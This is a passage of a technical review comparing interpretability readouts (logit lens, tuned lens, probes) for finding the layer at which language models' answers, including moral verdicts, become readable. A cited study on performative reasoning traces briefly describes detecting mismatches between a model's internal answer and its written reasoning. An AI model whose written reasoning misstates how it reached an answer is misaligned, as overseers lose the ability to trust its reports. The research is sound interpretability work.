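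Oskin's averages are more informative. In the middle layers, decoding accuracy was 5 to 8% with the logit lens and 30 to 36% with a learned linear map. However, these averages don't show the layer at which any particular answer first becomes readable.

### Probes on analogies and hurtful comments

Linear probes also tend to detect the answer at earlier layers than the logit lens does. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on each layer of Gemma-2-9B to pick the correct option in analogy questions. The classifier's probability for the correct option typically rose at an earlier layer than the logit lens's. They do not report how many layers earlier.

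*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) uses the task closest to moral judgment. Gemma 2 2B-IT labeled online comments from Civil Comments, a dataset for studying toxic language. With the original instruction, a linear probe reached most of its final accuracy by the middle of the network.

Aleksandrov and colleagues then adapted the prompt in three ways and used a tuned lens to find the onset layer, where the resulting advantage for the correct label became readable. In several configurations, the onset was earliest when they inserted learned vectors into every layer's attention, and later when they rewrote the instruction or added learned vectors only at the input. The model's weights and the task were the same each time, so the way a request enters the network can by itself move a tuned-lens onset. But one can't subtract these onsets from the probe's,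 because the probe decoded the labels themselves and the lens measured the improvement over the original prompt.

### Where the tuned lens made little difference

Three studies found that the tuned lens changed almost nothing. In each, the design may have hidden a shift.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked how well one model can stand in for another. On true-or-false questions about a passage, they computed the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false" at several depths, then measured the squared correlation of this difference between models. Replacing the logit lens with tuned lenses, trained on other questions from the same benchmark, had little effect on the correlations across depths. They call the test exploratory because it used 100 prompts and a single training run.

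A correlation stays the same if every reading is doubled or shifted by the same amount. A tuned lens is meant to correct errors of this kind, such as a layer that favours "false" on every question, so two lenses could give the same correlation at a layer but different onsets. The result still suggests that the tuned lens recovered little about individual questions that the logit lens had missed.

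*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examines whether a model internally settles on an answer before its written reasoning reaches it. The logit lens and the tuned lens agreed on at least 99.2% of the yes-or-no readings. Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into another prompt and has the model put it into words, agreed with the logit lens on only 75.6% of reasoning steps at middle depth.

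Two lenses can give the same yes-or-no reading even when their probabilities differ greatly. If one lens gives the answer a probability of 0.001 and the other 0.05, both readings are "no" at a threshold of 0.3, although the second probability is fifty times as high. This could easily happen here, because in Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the rise in the answer's probability took place in the last 13% of the layers in 12 of 14 configurations. In earlier layers, the readings may have matched simply because both probabilities were still below the threshold.

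Nadaf tested a tuned lens on 14 combinations of task and model in which steering the model towards the answer worked but the logit lens did not find it. The tuned lens brought only one of them above the study's threshold, which required the correct answer to be among the ten highest-ranked tokens on at least 10% of prompts. In the other 13, the share of prompts that met this top-ten criterion fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from no change (p = 0.11).

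But this was a much weaker lens than the usual one. Its map was diagonal:

T(h) = (1 + δ) ⊙ h + b

Here ⊙ multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its own factor. This diagonal map can scale and shift entries but can't move information from one entry to another. In the earlier two-entry example, the verdict is in the first entry and the model's answer depends on the second, so a diagonal map would not show the verdict even at a layer that contains it.

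Nadaf argues from this result that the missing answers aren't caused by a difference in coordinates between layers. The result rules out differences in scale and offset, but not rotations. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models, the diagonal map improved the match with the last layer by only 2.8%, and Nadaf infers that their middle layers already use nearly the same coordinates as the output. In Gemma-2-2B, however, Billa's tuned lens raised accuracy on geography at layer 22 from 26% to 70%. The models and prompts differ, but a small improvement from a diagonal map is not enough to conclude that the coordinates need no correction.

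### Answers that no decoder found

Nadaf then trained a nonlinear probe on the same hidden states, along with a control probe trained on shuffled answers. In ten of the 72 combinations of task and model in the main tally, steering had worked but the logit lens had missed the answer. The nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of those ten. In the other five, no decoder found it at any layer tested, although steering produced it 46 to 90% of the time.

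Three of these five are the same task, naming an object's colour, and the control probe makes it nearly impossible to pass. Common colours are so few that a probe can include the right one in its ten guesses without any information about the object. The real probe's guesses included the right colour 82 to 88% of the time, and the control's 88 to 99%. The control rightly prevents a false discovery, but its score is so high that the comparison can't detect real information either. A study of moral verdicts with two answer words would have an extreme form of this problem, and would need a measure such as the paired verdict gap.

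Even if some answers really are invisible at every layer, steering can still work, because these vectors specify only the task.

Comparing hidden states with something other than the output vocabulary can also make a large difference. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak et al., 2026) studied how 15 image-and-text models represent patches of an image. For each patch, it looked for the most similar hidden states among those of words in about three million captions. A GPT-5 judge found the matches relevant for 68% of patches, compared with 24% for the words from the logit lens, which did worst in early layers. The logit lens was at a disadvantage because the models never have to predict the next word at an image patch. The gap would probably be smaller at the final position of a moral prompt, where a model does have to predict it.

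### What makes the shift large or small

How freely the map can change the hidden state probably matters most, judging by the diagonal lens, but the training target matters too. Nadaf trained the lens to minimize squared error against the last hidden state, and the layers with the largest corrections tended to lose the most readability. Nadaf suggests that the lens learned to reproduce large components of the hidden state that are unrelated to the answer. The usual tuned lens avoids this because it is trained to match the model's predictions.

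An experiment by Aleksandrov and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained affine maps, each about the size of a tuned lens's map for one layer, to turn the last hidden state under the original instruction into the one under an adapted prompt. For the two adaptations with learned vectors, maps trained on squared error recovered 81% and 68% of the improvement in labelling. Adding the difference between the predicted word distributions to the loss raised these figures to 89% and 79%.

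The same experiment shows a risk of training a lens on the task of interest. With these maps, the model labelled comments much better than before without seeing the adapted prompt, so an affine map can evidently supply part of a task by itself. A tuned lens is instead trained to match the model's own unadapted prediction, but one trained only on moral prompts could still learn which words usually lead to which verdict and show that verdict at too early a layer. A lens trained on web text is less likely to learn this shortcut. Training on task data does not always cause a large shift, though, as the results of Nadaf and of Chlenski and colleagues show.

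How much a better lens can improve on the logit lens depends on the model. There was a lot of room for improvement in GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens failed at most layers. Nadaf's diagonal maps reduced the squared error by 24.9% in Mistral, 10.8% in Llama and 2.8% in Gemma-2, but readability hardly changed in any of the three families, so these percentages don't translate into layers.

The measure and the onset rule can shift the layer at which a verdict becomes readable as much as the lens does. A correct token ranks first only if it scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary, and a general bias towards common words can prevent that for many layers. A paired verdict gap compares only a few answer words and cancels most of this bias, so the tuned lens's constant b has less effect on the gap than on the accuracies in Billa's study.

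Fixed probability thresholds also cause problems. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, three of the five detectors of mismatches between a model's internal answer and its written reasoning never reached their thresholds in Gemma 3 27B, apparently because that model's output probabilities are compressed. All three worked in Gemma 3 12B. A threshold set as a fraction of each model's final value would be safer.

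### Against the effects of wording and model

The moral studies give some idea of how a two-to-five-layer shift compares with other sources of variation:

| What changes | Measurement | Difference in depth |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens to tuned lens | Correct token emerges, non-moral tasks, Gemma-2-2B (Billa) | 0.08–0.19 earlier |
| Logit lens to nonlinear probe | Correct token emerges, non-moral tasks, Gemma-2-2B (Billa) | From 0.69 earlier to 0.12 later |
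| Prompt ends in "is morally" instead of "is" | Half recovery by patching, moral pairs, median of 14 models (Liga and colleagues) | 0.14 later |
| Model, with the same prompts | Half recovery by patching, moral pairs, 14 models (Liga and colleagues) | Range of 0.24 without "morally", 0.32 with it |
| Llama-3.1-8B instead of Gemma-3-4B | Peak alignment of moral framing with "Yes" minus "No" (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz) | 0.17 later |
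| Answer words | Peak alignment of moral framing with nine word pairs, Gemma-3-4B (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz) | Up to 0.24 |

The rows use different measures, so small differences between them mean little. But switching from the logit lens to a tuned lens seems to move the result about as much as adding the word "morally", and less than switching between some pairs of models. If a verdict becomes readable at a depth of 0.6 in one paper and 0.75 in another, and the papers differ in model, prompt and lens, any of these could account for the difference. A shift of 0.15 would be meaningful within one experiment where only the lens changes.

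The difficulty of the question may also affect the result. When Minegishi and colleagues added more entities to an analogy puzzle, the logit lens's reading of the answer peaked at later layers. If moral questions behave the same way, the verdict would become readable at a later layer for a dilemma with several parties than for "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally".

The gap between probes and lenses can move the result by more layers than any other readout effect. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz found this gap on moral prompts, so it doesn't have to be inferred from other tasks. Their probe worked from the first layer, long before the logit-lens curves separated, though it may have relied on style and vocabulary.

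### How much of this applies to moral verdicts

The direction of the shift probably carries over to moral verdicts. In most models, a tuned lens should show a verdict no later than the logit lens, because it starts out as the logit lens and training brings it closer to the model's answer. The size of the shift is much less certain. Scaled to the depth of Gemma-3-4B, Billa's shift would move the separation from about layer 20 to somewhere between layers 13 and 18, but this is a guess based on small models and on questions with one correct token.

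The shift could be smaller than in Billa's tasks, because the paired verdict gap leaves less bias to correct and moral verdicts are rare in the text used to train the tuned lens. It could also be larger, because the logit lens misses most of the decisive information at layer 20 of Gemma-3-4B, and a full affine map might recover some of it. Even a large shift might partly reflect the tuned lens predicting a verdict from loaded words.

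The estimate of two to five layers does not apply to the depths of 0.6 to 0.9 that Liga and colleagues found with the Jacobian lens. That lens already corrects for differences between layers, so subtracting two to five layers would correct for them twice.

A direct test would take little compute. Billa trained the tuned lens for each model in about eight hours on a single consumer graphics card. The moral prompts already exist, and researchers could apply the patching control with matched harm words at the layers where the two lenses disagree.
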